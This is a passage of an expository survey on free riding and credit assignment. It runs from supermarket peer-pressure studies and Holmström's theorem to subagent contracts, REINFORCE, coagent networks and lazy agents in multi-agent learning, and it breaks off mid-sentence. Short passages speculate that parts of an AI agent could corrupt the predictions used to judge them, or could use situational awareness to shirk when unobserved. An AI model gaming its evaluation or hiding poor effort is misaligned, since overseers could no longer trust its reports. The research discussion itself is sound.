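In *Peers at Work* (2009), Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found peer pressure among supermarket cashiers. They used two years of scanner records from six shops in an American chain to measure how cashiers' speed changed as colleagues came and went. When the usual speed of the colleagues on a shift was 10 per cent higher, a cashier worked about 1.5 per cent faster. Cashiers sped up when faster colleagues could see them, but not when they could see the faster colleagues without being seen. This points to something like shame rather than imitation, since cashiers who were copying their colleagues would respond to the ones they could see. The cashiers earned no team bonus, but a slow cashier left more customers for the others to serve.

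Professional golfers seem to react differently. In *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) studied tournaments that group players at random. They suggest that workers learn with experience not to let social forces affect them. Golfers also compete against each other for prizes, so they have no reason to push a playing partner to do better.

Marc Knez and Duncan Simester studied a far larger team in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2001). In 1995 the airline promised its 35,000 hourly employees $65 each for every month it ranked among the top five American carriers for punctuality. Punctuality improved more at airports where Continental's own staff handled the flights than at airports where it used contractors, who did not get the bonus. Simple theory predicts no response, because one baggage handler could hardly affect the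 airline's ranking. Knez and Simester credit mutual monitoring in small work groups, whose members could see who was holding up a flight. The comparison is evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it is less direct evidence that peer monitoring was the cause.

The spread of teamwork is even weaker evidence. According to figures that Landeo and Spier cite, the share of firms with employees in self-managed teams rose from 27 to 72 per cent between 1987 and 1999. But in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2013) show that an employer may choose to measure only a team's total output even if its members put no pressure on one another. This can raise her cost of breaking an informal promise of a bonus, which makes the promise more believable.

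### When peers can replace a monitor

Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011), in *Monitoring in Teams*, tested Alchian and Demsetz's theory in an experiment. Participants tried team production without monitoring, with a central monitor and with peer monitoring. They then voted on whether to employ the central monitor, who kept a fixed share of the output, or to monitor one another, which allowed free riding. They usually preferred to monitor one another and turned to the central monitor when that failed.

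Specialists may have a greater advantage in larger markets. Wernerfelt (1990), in a comment on *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, conjectures that businesses such as credit bureaus work badly in small markets but improve as markets grow. Villagers may know better than a bank which of their neighbours will repay a loan, but in a city a credit bureau may know more than the neighbours do.

Team members can do a monitor's job if they see more than outsiders do, lose little by punishing each other and expect to keep working together. Ada and Ben can meet all three conditions in their original greenhouse. A careful partner can tell from the price when the other has been careless, which an outsider can't, and can respond by being careless from then on. The partner loses nothing by this once the other is careless too. Under equal shares, careful work brings each of them £150 a summer. A partner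 who turns careless gets £250 once and £100 in every later summer, so careful work earns more if the chance of another summer together is more than two in three. They then don't need Carla, whose contract left them with only £105 each. If hail could also lower the price, they would have to watch each other work, or they would sometimes end a good partnership because of hail.

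## Measurement costs inside a single agent

Ada and Ben shirk because careful tending is tedious and neither receives the full value of doing it. A part of a mind or a computer program may find nothing tedious, and the agent may be able to give every part the same full score. Whether the economic results apply inside an agent therefore depends on what its parts are like and how it rewards them.

### Four conditions

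*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Holmström's result in terms of private costs, hidden effort and a balanced budget. Applying the result to an agent's parts adds a requirement that economists usually take for granted with people, which is that incentives affect what they do. The full test is:

- the parts have objectives or costs of their own;
- their actions are hidden from whatever sets their rewards;
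- they divide a reward among them, instead of each receiving the whole of it;
- they respond to incentives.

A part with no objectives or costs of its own gains nothing by doing less. Shirking therefore requires a part to have its own objectives or costs, which is close to Alchian and Demsetz's condition that each input have a holder who bears the burden of supplying it. If the agent can see what each part does, it can reward the work directly, as Ada and Ben could with a camera. If a part behaves the same way under every sharing rule, changing the rule cannot make its work worse or better.

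Parts can respond to incentives without understanding them. Suppose a training process copies the parts that collect the most reward and deletes the rest. After many rounds, the surviving parts will behave as if they were seeking reward, although none of them planned to. Selection can also give parts something like their own objectives, since what helps a part survive may not help the whole.

Even when all four conditions hold, there are still ways around Holmström's theorem, such as an outside claimant or results that show who did not shirk.

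### Why a common reward escapes the budget

Ada and Ben divide the money from the sale of the crop, so each extra pound for Ada is a pound less for Ben. A program can instead give every component the whole of a common reward, because it can send the same score, such as 1,200, to each of them.

This removes the step on which Holmström's proof depends, that the members' marginal shares add up to 1. Under a common reward, every member's marginal share is 1, as efficient effort requires. For the team of ten whose output is the sum of their efforts, the results are:

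| | Equal shares | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| A member's reward for one more unit of output | 0.1 | 1 |
| Effort by each member | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 10 |
| All rewards added together | 1 | 100 |

If the rewards were money, someone would have to supply the other 90, as the outsider does in Kirstein and Cooter's contract. A program can copy a number ten times without anyone making up a difference, so it needs no outsider who might bribe a part to shirk.

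A common reward still has to be worth enough to the parts. If they have costs of their own, such as energy, and a unit of score is worth only half a unit of cost to them, their effort will be 0.5 instead of 1. To set the scale of the reward correctly, the designer has to know something about those costs. The parts can also get stuck on a poor outcome, as the couple who share their money can.

Whether a common reward is efficient also depends on whose benefit counts. If the score is only a way to steer the parts, an output of 10 is worth 10 to the designer, and an effort of 1 from each part is efficient. But if the parts value the score, each unit of output benefits all ten of them, and they would do best with an effort of 10 each. Each would then get 100 − 50 = 50, compared with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 at an effort of 1. No part would raise its effort alone, because it would bear the whole cost of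 the extra work and receive only a tenth of the total benefit.

Some resources inside an agent cannot be copied, including processor time and the glucose and oxygen that neurons use. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides a fixed supply among three brain systems. Each system's objective is to perform its own task as well as possible. The coordinator's objective is the best total performance, but it lacks information about how much two of the systems need.

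Suppose three equally important tasks need 4, 5 and 6 units, but only 12 units are available. If each further unit of shortage does more harm than the last, a coordinator who knew these needs would leave every task 1 unit short. But a system that would otherwise go short can gain by overstating its need. Alonso and colleagues find that the best rule guarantees each system a minimum and gives it more only if another system leaves part of its allocation unused. A system with an easy task can then get everything it needs and perform flawlessly, which would never happen if the coordinator knew all the needs.

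These systems divide a fixed sum, but their needs are hidden rather than their effort. This kind of problem is adverse selection, in which one side has information that the other lacks before they deal with each other. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* distinguishes it from moral hazard. Alonso and colleagues cite brain scans in which doing two tasks at once activates less tissue than the two tasks do separately. The scans support the assumption that resources are scarce, but they don't show that any system would exaggerate its needs.

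### Parasites and the bucket brigade

Some early learning programs divided a reward among their parts. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, which consisted of many small rules that passed reward to one another. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an early scheme for this called the bucket brigade. A rule that produced a good output received a reward and passed some back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same.

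Suppose rule C earns 100 and passes 50 to rule B, which passes 25 to rule A. If a new rule P activates C just before B would, P collects the 50 that would have gone to B and contributes nothing. Demski calls such rules parasites and reports that the problem proved hard to solve.

Free riding can occur among the rules even though they have no effort to save. They compete for a divided reward, and the payment scheme doesn't distinguish useful activations from useless ones. Money also determines which rules have influence, so the system favours rules that collect it.

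Paying each rule its marginal contribution would leave P with nothing, because C would have produced the same output without it. But calculating that contribution requires knowing what C would have done without P. One group of researchers avoided this problem by evolving whole sets of rules and judging each set by its total performance. The rules in a set then succeeded or failed together, so none could gain at the others' expense, but the total did not show which rule had helped. According to Demski, backpropagation later did properly what the bucket brigade had attempted.

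### Why learning to act may need a model

Demski defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements", where the strategy consists of interacting pieces. The pieces could be rules, people or a neural network. He argues that an agent learning to act needs a model, meaning some way of predicting what its actions lead to. The argument runs as follows:

1. To learn, an agent needs to find a change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
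2. When it learns to predict, each observation supplies one. If it gave rain a 30 per cent chance and it rained, a higher figure would have been better.
3. When it learns to act, it sees only the reward for what it did. It doesn't know which of its earlier actions earned the reward, or what other actions would have earned.
4. It therefore has to get the direction of improvement from something that can estimate these missing facts, which means from predictions.

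On this view, an agent learns to act by first learning to predict how well things will go, then using the predictions to judge its actions. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning work this way. One component, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates the total future reward. If the estimate rises after an action, the action gets credit, even if the reward arrives much later. Researchers usually call these methods model-free because they do not predict the state of the world, but Demski counts the critic as a kind of model.

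Readers of the first version of Demski's essay objected that policy-gradient methods learn without a model. These methods credit a reward to every action that came before it, and the undeserved credit averages out over many trials. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a fraction of the profits without knowing whether she earned them. He replies that the averaging seems to require the agent to keep returning to the same situations, a property called ergodicity, and that the real world may take far too long to repeat itself. He is unsure exactly which assumptions the method needs.

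Without a model, Ada could need hundreds of summers to learn the effect of a single decision. Suppose she makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions each summer by tossing a coin, and the better choice in each adds £10 to the crop's price. Together, the other 99 decisions typically move the price by about £50. She could compare summers when she opened the vents early with summers when she didn't, but it would take about 400 summers for the £10 difference to reach twice its typical error. She could use the same records to assess the other 99 decisions, provided the greenhouse and the climate had not changed in the meantime. If she already knew that closed vents cause rot, she might need only one rotten crop to assess her decision about the vents.

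The objection therefore weakens Demski's claim without removing the problem. An agent can learn to act without a model, but it may learn very slowly. Slow learning matters little for a program that can play a million simulated games, although Demski would say that the simulator is a model of the environment.

Demski accepts evolution as a counterexample, since it improves organisms without predicting anything, using reproductive success directly as feedback. But an organism cannot learn this way during its own life, because the method works by letting some organisms die out. People who run artificial evolution also have to decide which candidates to keep, so they need another source of feedback.

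Like Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, the model estimates what each part added and takes resources to run. Unlike the monitor, it doesn't need the residual as an incentive, because its forecasts can be checked against events. However, credit depends on estimates of what would have happened without a particular part, and those can't be checked directly against events.

Demski also worries that if the parts that choose actions can influence the predictions used to judge them, they may corrupt those predictions, much as parasites corrupted the bucket brigade. But completely separating action selection from prediction has a disadvantage, since the agent's goals should affect what it predicts and how much processing power it spends on each prediction.

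### Conflict inside a brain

A learning agent can have this credit problem even if all its parts serve the same goal. Economists have also modelled minds whose parts have different goals. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models the brain as two systems with three sources of conflict: one system has information the other lacks, one looks further ahead, and one may want things more than they are worth.

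Brocas and Carrillo's 2005 presentation of *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* sets out a version with the first two conflicts. A person works and consumes in two periods. A shortsighted system, A₁ in the first period and A₂ in the second, cares only about the present, while a forward-looking system P cares about both periods:

- A₁ gets θ₁u(c₁) − n₁;
- A₂ gets θ₂u(c₂) − n₂;
- P gets the sum of the two.

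Here c is consumption, n is labour and θ is how much consumption is worth in that period. The person can work only a limited amount in each period, and savings earn interest. P can impose any rule on the shortsighted system, but only that system observes θ.

If P knew θ₁, it would make the person work as much as possible in the first period to earn interest, and would allow more consumption when θ₁ was high. Work and consumption in that period would be unrelated. But P does not know θ₁, and A₁ ignores the future, so A₁ would always act as if θ₁ were high.

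Suppose a treat is worth six hours of work to A₁ on a special day and two hours on an ordinary day. A₁ always takes the treat if it requires no extra work, but takes it only on special days if it requires four extra hours that day. Brocas and Carrillo's 2006 working paper sums up the best rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Under this rule, the person has to work less than the maximum on ordinary days and so loses some interest. The second period has no future to neglect, so P and A₂ agree and P imposes no restriction.

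Brocas and Carrillo show that these two conflicts can also make a person behave impatiently, but less so over time, even though their model does not assume this impatience. When the conflict comes instead from wanting things too much, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

The shortsighted system has its own objective and responds to the rules. But P can see both work and consumption, and the systems do not divide a joint product. Holmström's theorem therefore does not apply, although the person still does worse than if P had full information. The evidence for the model is also limited. In 2005, Brocas and Carrillo said neuroscience supported the claims that the systems conflict and have restricted access to each other's information, but they had no evidence yet that one system governs the other or that the shortsighted one holds the private information.

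*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* objects more fundamentally that interests within a person can't have their own utility functions. On this view, a person who wants different things on two occasions is one agent facing different rewards and punishments. If this is right, Brocas and Carrillo's model might still predict how people link treats to work, but that would not show that parts of a brain can gain anything by shirking.

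Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analyse decision-making systems that serve a single purpose under physiological limits. They prove that the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even when natural selection acts only on the whole. Internal conflict is therefore not necessarily a flaw that evolution failed to remove.

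A simple example shows how limits could have this effect. Suppose an animal should leave its burrow when the food outside outweighs the danger, with both rated from 0 to 10, but no single circuit can sense both. One circuit pushes the animal out with a force equal to the food rating, another holds it back with a force equal to the danger rating, and the stronger force wins. With food at 3 and danger at 8, the first circuit acting alone would send the animal out into serious danger, but the second overrides it and the animal stays in, and together the two circuits always produce the right choice.

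Components with opposed objectives can therefore still produce an efficient result. In this example, neither circuit gains by exaggerating, because selection acts only on the whole animal. If each circuit were instead rewarded whenever it won, as rules were in the bucket brigade, circuits that exaggerated would spread and the animal would make worse choices.

### Contracts between subagents

Subagents might agree to act as one even if they want different things. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) begins with systems with incomplete preferences, which sometimes refuse to swap either of two options for the other. He shows that a committee can represent such a system if every member has a veto. If one member wants pepperoni pizza and the other wants mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can take the committee's money through a cycle of trades, but no single utility function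 describes its choices. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, whose choices depend on which traders have become rich.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee can do better by signing a contract. In their example, John and David value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
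| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their pizza, and each can veto a swap. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, both give up these vetoes. The two swaps together take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. If one kind of offer is more common, the contract uses a random draw to decide who gives up his veto, with the odds set so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep contracting until they act like a single agent with one utility function.

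The argument assumes that the subagents have the same beliefs about future offers, can sign any contract and don't let bargaining break down. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign, although in the basic model they ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell discuss these assumptions, but the argument also assumes that John and David will keep their agreement.

Suppose John lets the anchovy through and an offer of pepperoni then arrives. Accepting it would lower David's value from 3 to 2. If David can still veto it, he will, and John will be left with 1. John can foresee this, so he vetoes the anchovy. A random draw has a similar weakness, because whoever loses it has a reason to back out.

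John would at least see David use the veto, so enforcing this contract requires no costly measurement. But if David takes the calls from pizzerias and John sees only the pizza, David can claim that nobody offered pepperoni. The contract then depends on a hidden action, as it does for Ada and Ben. The same difficulty arises if a contract requires a subagent to search thoroughly or check something carefully.

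Wentworth and Lorell could reply that subagents don't need an outside court. They describe a system that can "contract/precommit/self-modify", and suggest that a designer, evolution or training might set its preferences in advance. If a rewrite removes David's veto, no agreement about the veto needs enforcing. This reply works well for vetoes but less well for work, because removing a veto doesn't ensure that a subagent searches thoroughly. A more drastic rewrite could give John and David the same objective. That would remove the moral hazard, but the system would still have to find out which part had caused a bad result.

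In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley questions whether an agent with incomplete preferences needs a contract at all. He proposes a "Caprice Rule", under which the agent rejects a plan if another available plan is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It can choose freely among the rest. Under this rule, an agent that foresees the offer of pepperoni will accept the anchovy, since it won't settle for mushroom when it could have pepperoni. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that agents seldom know which offers will come, and Thornley replies that they can plan using probabilities.

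The Caprice Rule may work for an agent with a single decision-maker, but committee members with vetoes would still need to trust one another. After accepting the anchovy, the committee may keep it or move on to pepperoni. John gains on average only if the committee moves on more than half the time, so he has to rely on David not to veto the move.

More recent work examines when a subagent would want to join a group. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives each member its own probabilities for the possible outcomes and a welfare score for each outcome. Its test for joining is whether a member's expected welfare is at least as high under the group's pooled probabilities as under its own. In one version, a member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Suppose one member gives an outcome 80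 per cent and another 90 per cent. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives about 86 per cent, so the first member gains and the second loses. The test leaves out the cost of effort and whether members do what the group decides.

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents have situational awareness, meaning they know something about the system they belong to. Ngo admits that this is speculative, but finds it hard to describe people's inner conflicts without it. A subagent would need some of this awareness to make a contract deliberately, and the same awareness could help it recognise when nobody would notice a breach. The subagents most able to make contracts may therefore also be the most able to shirk.

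## Learning units that all receive the same reward

A neural network can learn without anyone working out what each part contributed. Each unit turns inputs into an output, partly at random, and all units receive the same score for how well the whole network did. After a high score, each unit becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Shirking is not a problem, because the units share this reward and none gains anything by doing less. But the score depends on every unit's output, so it is hard to tell from the score whether a given unit's output helped.

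### Hedonistic neurons

In 1982 Harry Klopf proposed that neurons are hedonistic, meaning that each one seeks excitation and avoids inhibition. He thought this could explain how animals learn through conditioning. Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, see a deep resemblance between his proposal and later networks of learning units. But each of Klopf's neurons receives its own excitation, and what excites one may not help the animal, so the neurons' interests could conflict.

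Later models gave every unit the same signal. Andrew Barto wrote in 1985 about "self-interested" elements that resembled neurons. According to *Democratic Reinforcement*, these elements could learn only from a feedback signal that the environment broadcast to all of them. In the 1999 technical report *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn*, Bartlett and Baxter treated spiking neurons as agents that all try to raise one long-term average reward. They found that the neurons could reach a local optimum, a state that no small change improves, without communicating explicitly about their learning. In 2003, Sebastian Seung applied the idea to individual synapses, the connections between neurons. Each "hedonistic synapse" needs to detect only whether it has just released its chemical signal and what reward followed.

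### The REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave such units a general learning rule, which he named REINFORCE. The simplest case is a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let R₁ be the average reward when it outputs 1, and R₀ the average when it outputs 0. The expected reward is then

J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀,

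which rises with p at a rate of R₁ − R₀. The unit has no record of either average and sees only the reward r from one trial at a time. After each trial, REINFORCE changes p by

- αr/p if the unit output 1;
- −αr/(1 − p) if it output 0.

Here α is a small step size. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the unit tries a rare output less often. The first change happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average change is

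p × αR₁/p − (1 − p) × αR₀/(1 − p) = α(R₁ − R₀).

On average, then, the unit moves in the direction that raises expected reward, at a speed proportional to the possible gain.

Units in a real network also have inputs and adjustable weights. Williams's general rule changes each weight in proportion to the reward times the derivative of ln g with respect to that weight, where g is the probability of the output the unit gave. For a common type of unit with outputs 0 and 1, the weight on an input xⱼ changes by αr(y − p)xⱼ, where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, y is the output and p is the probability that the output is 1. All these quantities except the reward are available at the unit.

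### Why separate updates help the whole team

The same calculation works for a unit in a team. R₁ and R₀ now average over everything the other units might do, including how later units react to this one's output. The unit's own p affects how often it outputs 1 but doesn't change R₁ or R₀. The team's expected reward therefore still rises with this unit's p at a rate of R₁ − R₀, and the unit's update follows that rate on average. Since this is true of every unit, the updates together follow the gradient of the team's expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest.

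Suppose two units run the greenhouse instead of Ada and Ben. An output of 1 means careful tending, which costs a unit nothing, and each unit receives the whole price of the crop. Each starts with a 0.5 probability of being careful. When the first unit is careful, the price is equally likely to be £1,200 or £500, for an average of £850. When it is careless, the average is £350. Its update therefore follows a slope of £500, the difference between the two averages. If its probability rises to 0.51, the expected price rises by 0.01 × £500, from £600 to £605. The first unit needs no information about what the second one did to make this update.

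This works because each unit receives the whole reward, so it cannot gain at the team's expense.

Following the gradient does not guarantee the best result. Williams reports that in simulations the method tended to settle at local optima and was generally very slow even when it succeeded. It was slower still when the reward came only at the end of a long episode, because the rule then spreads credit evenly over every earlier step.

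### How noise grows with the number of units

To see why learning is slow, suppose the reward is the sum of N independent outputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each unit's output accounts for only 1/N of the variance in the reward, and the rest is noise in that unit's learning signal. Each unit should raise its probability of outputting 1, but the update from a single trial will often lower it.

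One remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so the rule uses r − b instead of r. A running average of past rewards works well as b. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update as long as b doesn't depend on the unit's current output. The amount subtracted from the update is b/p with probability p and −b/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, which averages to zero.

A baseline can also change what a unit learns. Suppose a lone unit receives a reward of 10 for an output of 1 and 9 for an output of 0. Without a baseline, both rewards are positive, so every trial makes the unit more likely to repeat its last output, and an unlucky run can lead it to settle on 0. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 leaves 0.5 for an output of 1 and −0.5 for an output of 0, so every trial makes an output of 1 more likely. Williams could not derive the best baseline from his theory, but he considered it undeniable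 that an adaptive baseline helps in practice.

In the team whose reward is a sum, we can calculate how many trials each unit needs before its average update is twice as large as the typical error in that average:

| Units | No baseline | Average reward as baseline | Each unit scored on its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 36 | 1 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 400 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 4,000 | 1 |

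Without a baseline, the number of trials needed to learn grows roughly with the square of the team's size. A baseline removes the noise caused by the size of the average reward, but not the noise caused by other units' choices, so the number of trials still grows in proportion to the team's size. It doesn't grow faster because all the units can learn from the same trials.

The last column uses the same baseline idea but gives each unit its own signal, like the difference rewards described earlier. This removes all the noise here because the units' outputs are added together.

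### Perturbing units or weights

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated exactly how much speed a network loses by learning from one score. Their network had n inputs and m outputs, and each output was a weighted sum of the inputs. Its task was to copy another network of the same kind, using random examples. They compared three methods:

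- Direct gradient descent calculates how every weight should change.
- Node perturbation adds a little random noise to each output and checks whether the total error rises or falls. It is a form of REINFORCE.
- Weight perturbation adds the noise to each weight instead.

The two perturbation methods take larger steps in the wrong directions when they have more random changes to sort out, so they need lower learning rates to avoid becoming unstable. At the best learning rate for each method, the speeds are as follows:

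| Method | Random changes per trial | Fall in average error per example | Examples needed to halve the error with 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | None | 1/(n + 2) | 15 |
| Node perturbation | m | 1/[(m + 2)(n + 2)] | 410 |
| Weight perturbation | mn | 1/[(mn + 2)(n + 2)] | 7,700 |

The figures leave out a small error that the two perturbation methods never remove, which depends on how much noise they add. In large networks, node perturbation is about m times slower than direct gradient descent, and weight perturbation is about n times slower than node perturbation. Node perturbation is faster than weight perturbation because it uses the fact that a weight matters only through its effect on the unit's output. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation for why weight perturbation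 needs much smaller steps or more averaging as a network grows.

Changing one weight at a time does not avoid the problem, because although each trial is less noisy, the network has to go through all its weights in turn. In the 2005 journal version of the study, changing all the weights at once was faster, by a factor that does not depend on the size of the network.

With a low enough learning rate, all three methods reduce the error at the same speed, because the random errors in the updates cancel out over many small steps and leave only the movement along the gradient. A single score therefore limits how fast the network can safely learn but doesn't change its average direction. Node perturbation can also nearly match direct gradient descent in a large network that has few outputs. Werfel and colleagues assumed that the inputs vary equally in every direction, which is close to the worst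 case, and warn that their ratios do not apply to every problem.

### Coagent networks

The units in a team can be more complicated than an on-off switch. A coagent, short for conjugate agent, is a part of a network that runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm and treats the rest of the network as part of its environment. In *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks*, Thomas (2011) gave each coagent an update that uses only its own input and output and a critic's prediction error, which the critic broadcasts to all coagents. The critic's prediction acts as a baseline that adapts to the situation.

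Kostas, Nota and Thomas proved that this works even though each coagent's environment changes whenever the others learn. If every coagent follows an unbiased estimate of its own gradient at the network's current settings, the whole network follows the gradient of its expected reward. Under some technical assumptions, and with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, that gradient converges to zero. An earlier proof, from 2011, covered only two coagents and did not establish that its decision problem was the one a coagent actually faces.

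Kostas and colleagues also extended the result to coagents that act at different times or send signals in loops. The proof replaces each coagent with two. One decides whether to act now, and the other either chooses a new output or repeats the last one. The resulting network has no loops or timing differences, so the original theorem applies. They checked the result by slightly changing a network's settings and measuring the change in its reward, and the measurements supported the theorem.

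The theorem does not cover learning speed. *Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), from the same line of research, tested whether noise would prevent a larger team from learning a hard task. Forty coagents had to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. Thirty-two each sent a 0 or 1 to the other eight, which controlled the robot. Over 100 runs, the network averaged a score of 4,187, well above the 2,600 that the researchers regarded as reasonable walking. PPO, a standard algorithm that uses backpropagation, averaged 5,742 over 30 runs. The coagents' algorithm was much simpler and used each piece of experience only once, so the single broadcast signal may not explain the whole difference. Forty coagents is also a small team, though each had more than 200 adjustable numbers.

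### Reducing the noise with signals between neighbours

*MAP Propagation Algorithm* (Chung, 2020) addresses the noise that comes from the units' own randomness. Suppose a network turns left and receives a high reward, although one of its hidden units happened to push towards the right. Plain REINFORCE would make that unit more likely to push right again. Chung's method first shifts the hidden units' values towards those that best explain the left turn, then applies REINFORCE. Each unit makes this shift by exchanging information with the layers directly above and below it.

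He tested the method on four standard control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The average scores over ten runs were as follows, with higher scores being better:

| Task | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with Thomas's noise reduction | MAP propagation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −148 | −149 | −100 | −106 |
| CartPole | 47 | 113 | 460 | 459 |
| LunarLander | −62 | −55 | 128 | 105 |
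| MountainCar | −36 | −5 | 39 | 4 |

Thomas's noise reduction randomly switches off some units' exploration. MAP propagation did much better and performed about as well as backpropagation. Its lead in MountainCar probably came from better exploration, since most of the networks trained with backpropagation got stuck early on.

To get this improvement, Chung used 20 rounds of adjustment for every decision, and the connections that carry information back have to mirror those that carry it forward. Chung also proves that for hidden units whose outputs follow a normal distribution, the method gives the same update as backpropagation once the values have fully settled. His results therefore support the value of signals specific to each unit more than the power of a broadcast reward alone.

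### How far a single score can scale

Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, reports how well a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a single score. In experiments from his 2023 master's thesis, he trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. He used weight perturbation, so each of the network's nearly 80,000 weights had to learn from the same change in the total error.

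After ten passes through the training images, a network trained by weight perturbation recognised 90.2 per cent of new digits, compared with 97.4 per cent for one trained by backpropagation. With much longer training and large batches of images, weight perturbation reached about 97 per cent. One of these runs made 30,000 passes and finished at about 96.8 per cent, still slightly below backpropagation's score after ten. The low scores in short runs were therefore due more to slow learning than to a limit on what the network could learn.

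Adding layers made the results worse. A network with five hidden layers reached only 73.1 per cent accuracy after ten passes. In longer training with batches of 4,000 images, its accuracy rose and then collapsed, but with batches of 10,000 it reached about 93 per cent. Lower learning rates and averaging several perturbations made deep networks more stable, but they still didn't match backpropagation.

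Better methods may narrow the gap. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) argues that node perturbation learns much faster if the network first removes correlations between the inputs to each layer. Inoue also mentions methods that fine-tune language models without backpropagation, but fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned most of what it needs. The evidence from digit recognition suggests that a broadcast score can train a small network well, but only with thousands of times as many passes through the data.

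### When slow learning becomes shirking

A slow team and a shirking team can both produce too little, but for different reasons. To see the difference, return to the two units in the greenhouse and suppose the designer can divide the price between them, charge each unit £450 whenever it is careful, or do both. The table shows how much a unit gains by being careful instead of careless:

| What each unit receives | Gain if the other is careful | Gain if the other is careless |
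|---|---|---|
| The whole price | £700 | £300 |
| Half the price | £350 | £150 |
| The whole price, less its own cost | £250 | −£150 |
| Half the price, less its own cost | −£100 | −£300 |

In the first two rows, the units learn to be careful. Halving the reward only halves the size of their updates, which the designer can correct by doubling the step size. Dividing a reward equally therefore does not cause shirking among units that have no costs.

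In the third row, each unit receives the whole price but bears only the cost of its own care. Its updates follow the gradient of the team's surplus, because its own cost is the only cost it can change. A unit will learn to be careless if the other is careful less than three eighths of the time, and both may end up careless. This is a failure to coordinate, which could also happen to the couple who share their money. The units would avoid it if both started out careful often enough.

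The units in the fourth row are in the same position as Ada and Ben under equal shares, and they learn to shirk. A cost that each unit bears alone can therefore turn slow learning into shirking when the unit receives only part of the benefit. A designer who charges units for the electricity they use can avoid this by giving every unit the whole score, on the same scale as the charge. A private reward can have the same effect as a private cost, for example if a unit is rewarded for its own excitation, as Klopf's neurons were.

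More training helps tell the two problems apart. Units that learn slowly make mistakes in both directions and improve with more trials or a better baseline, whereas units that shirk make mistakes that save them effort or earn them a private reward. In the fourth row, a better baseline would only make the units careless sooner.

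## Free riding among AI agents with a shared task

An AI agent that does almost nothing for its team is not necessarily free riding, because it may have nothing to gain from being idle. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes teams whose members all receive the same reward from mixed-motive groups, whose members receive individual rewards. Unless agents bear private costs, they can gain at the team's expense only in a mixed-motive group.

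### Lazy agents under a common reward

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described a "lazy agent" problem in teams of two. One agent learned something useful, and the other stopped learning because its experiments interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward. They compared this to training two footballers on the number of goals their team scores. The weaker player usually misses, learns not to shoot, and so never gets the practice. The team shares any short-run gain from the player's idling, so the problem is the learning signal.

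Their remedy, value decomposition, splits an estimate of the team's future reward into one part for each agent:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂).

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. The network learns both parts from the team's reward alone, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part. In seven small maze tasks, this method worked much better than treating the pair as one agent or letting each learn separately. In the hardest task, fetching objects through a single corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights, which let each agent do whatever the other had learned.

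An additive estimate cannot represent how an action's value depends on what the partner does. In the greenhouse, for example, care adds to the surplus only if the partner is careful too. An additive estimate gives care a single value, roughly the average over what the partner has been doing, so two agents that are rarely careful may stay careless.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA, which keeps one estimate for the whole team. A critic estimates the team's future reward Q for every action an agent could have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. The agent's credit is

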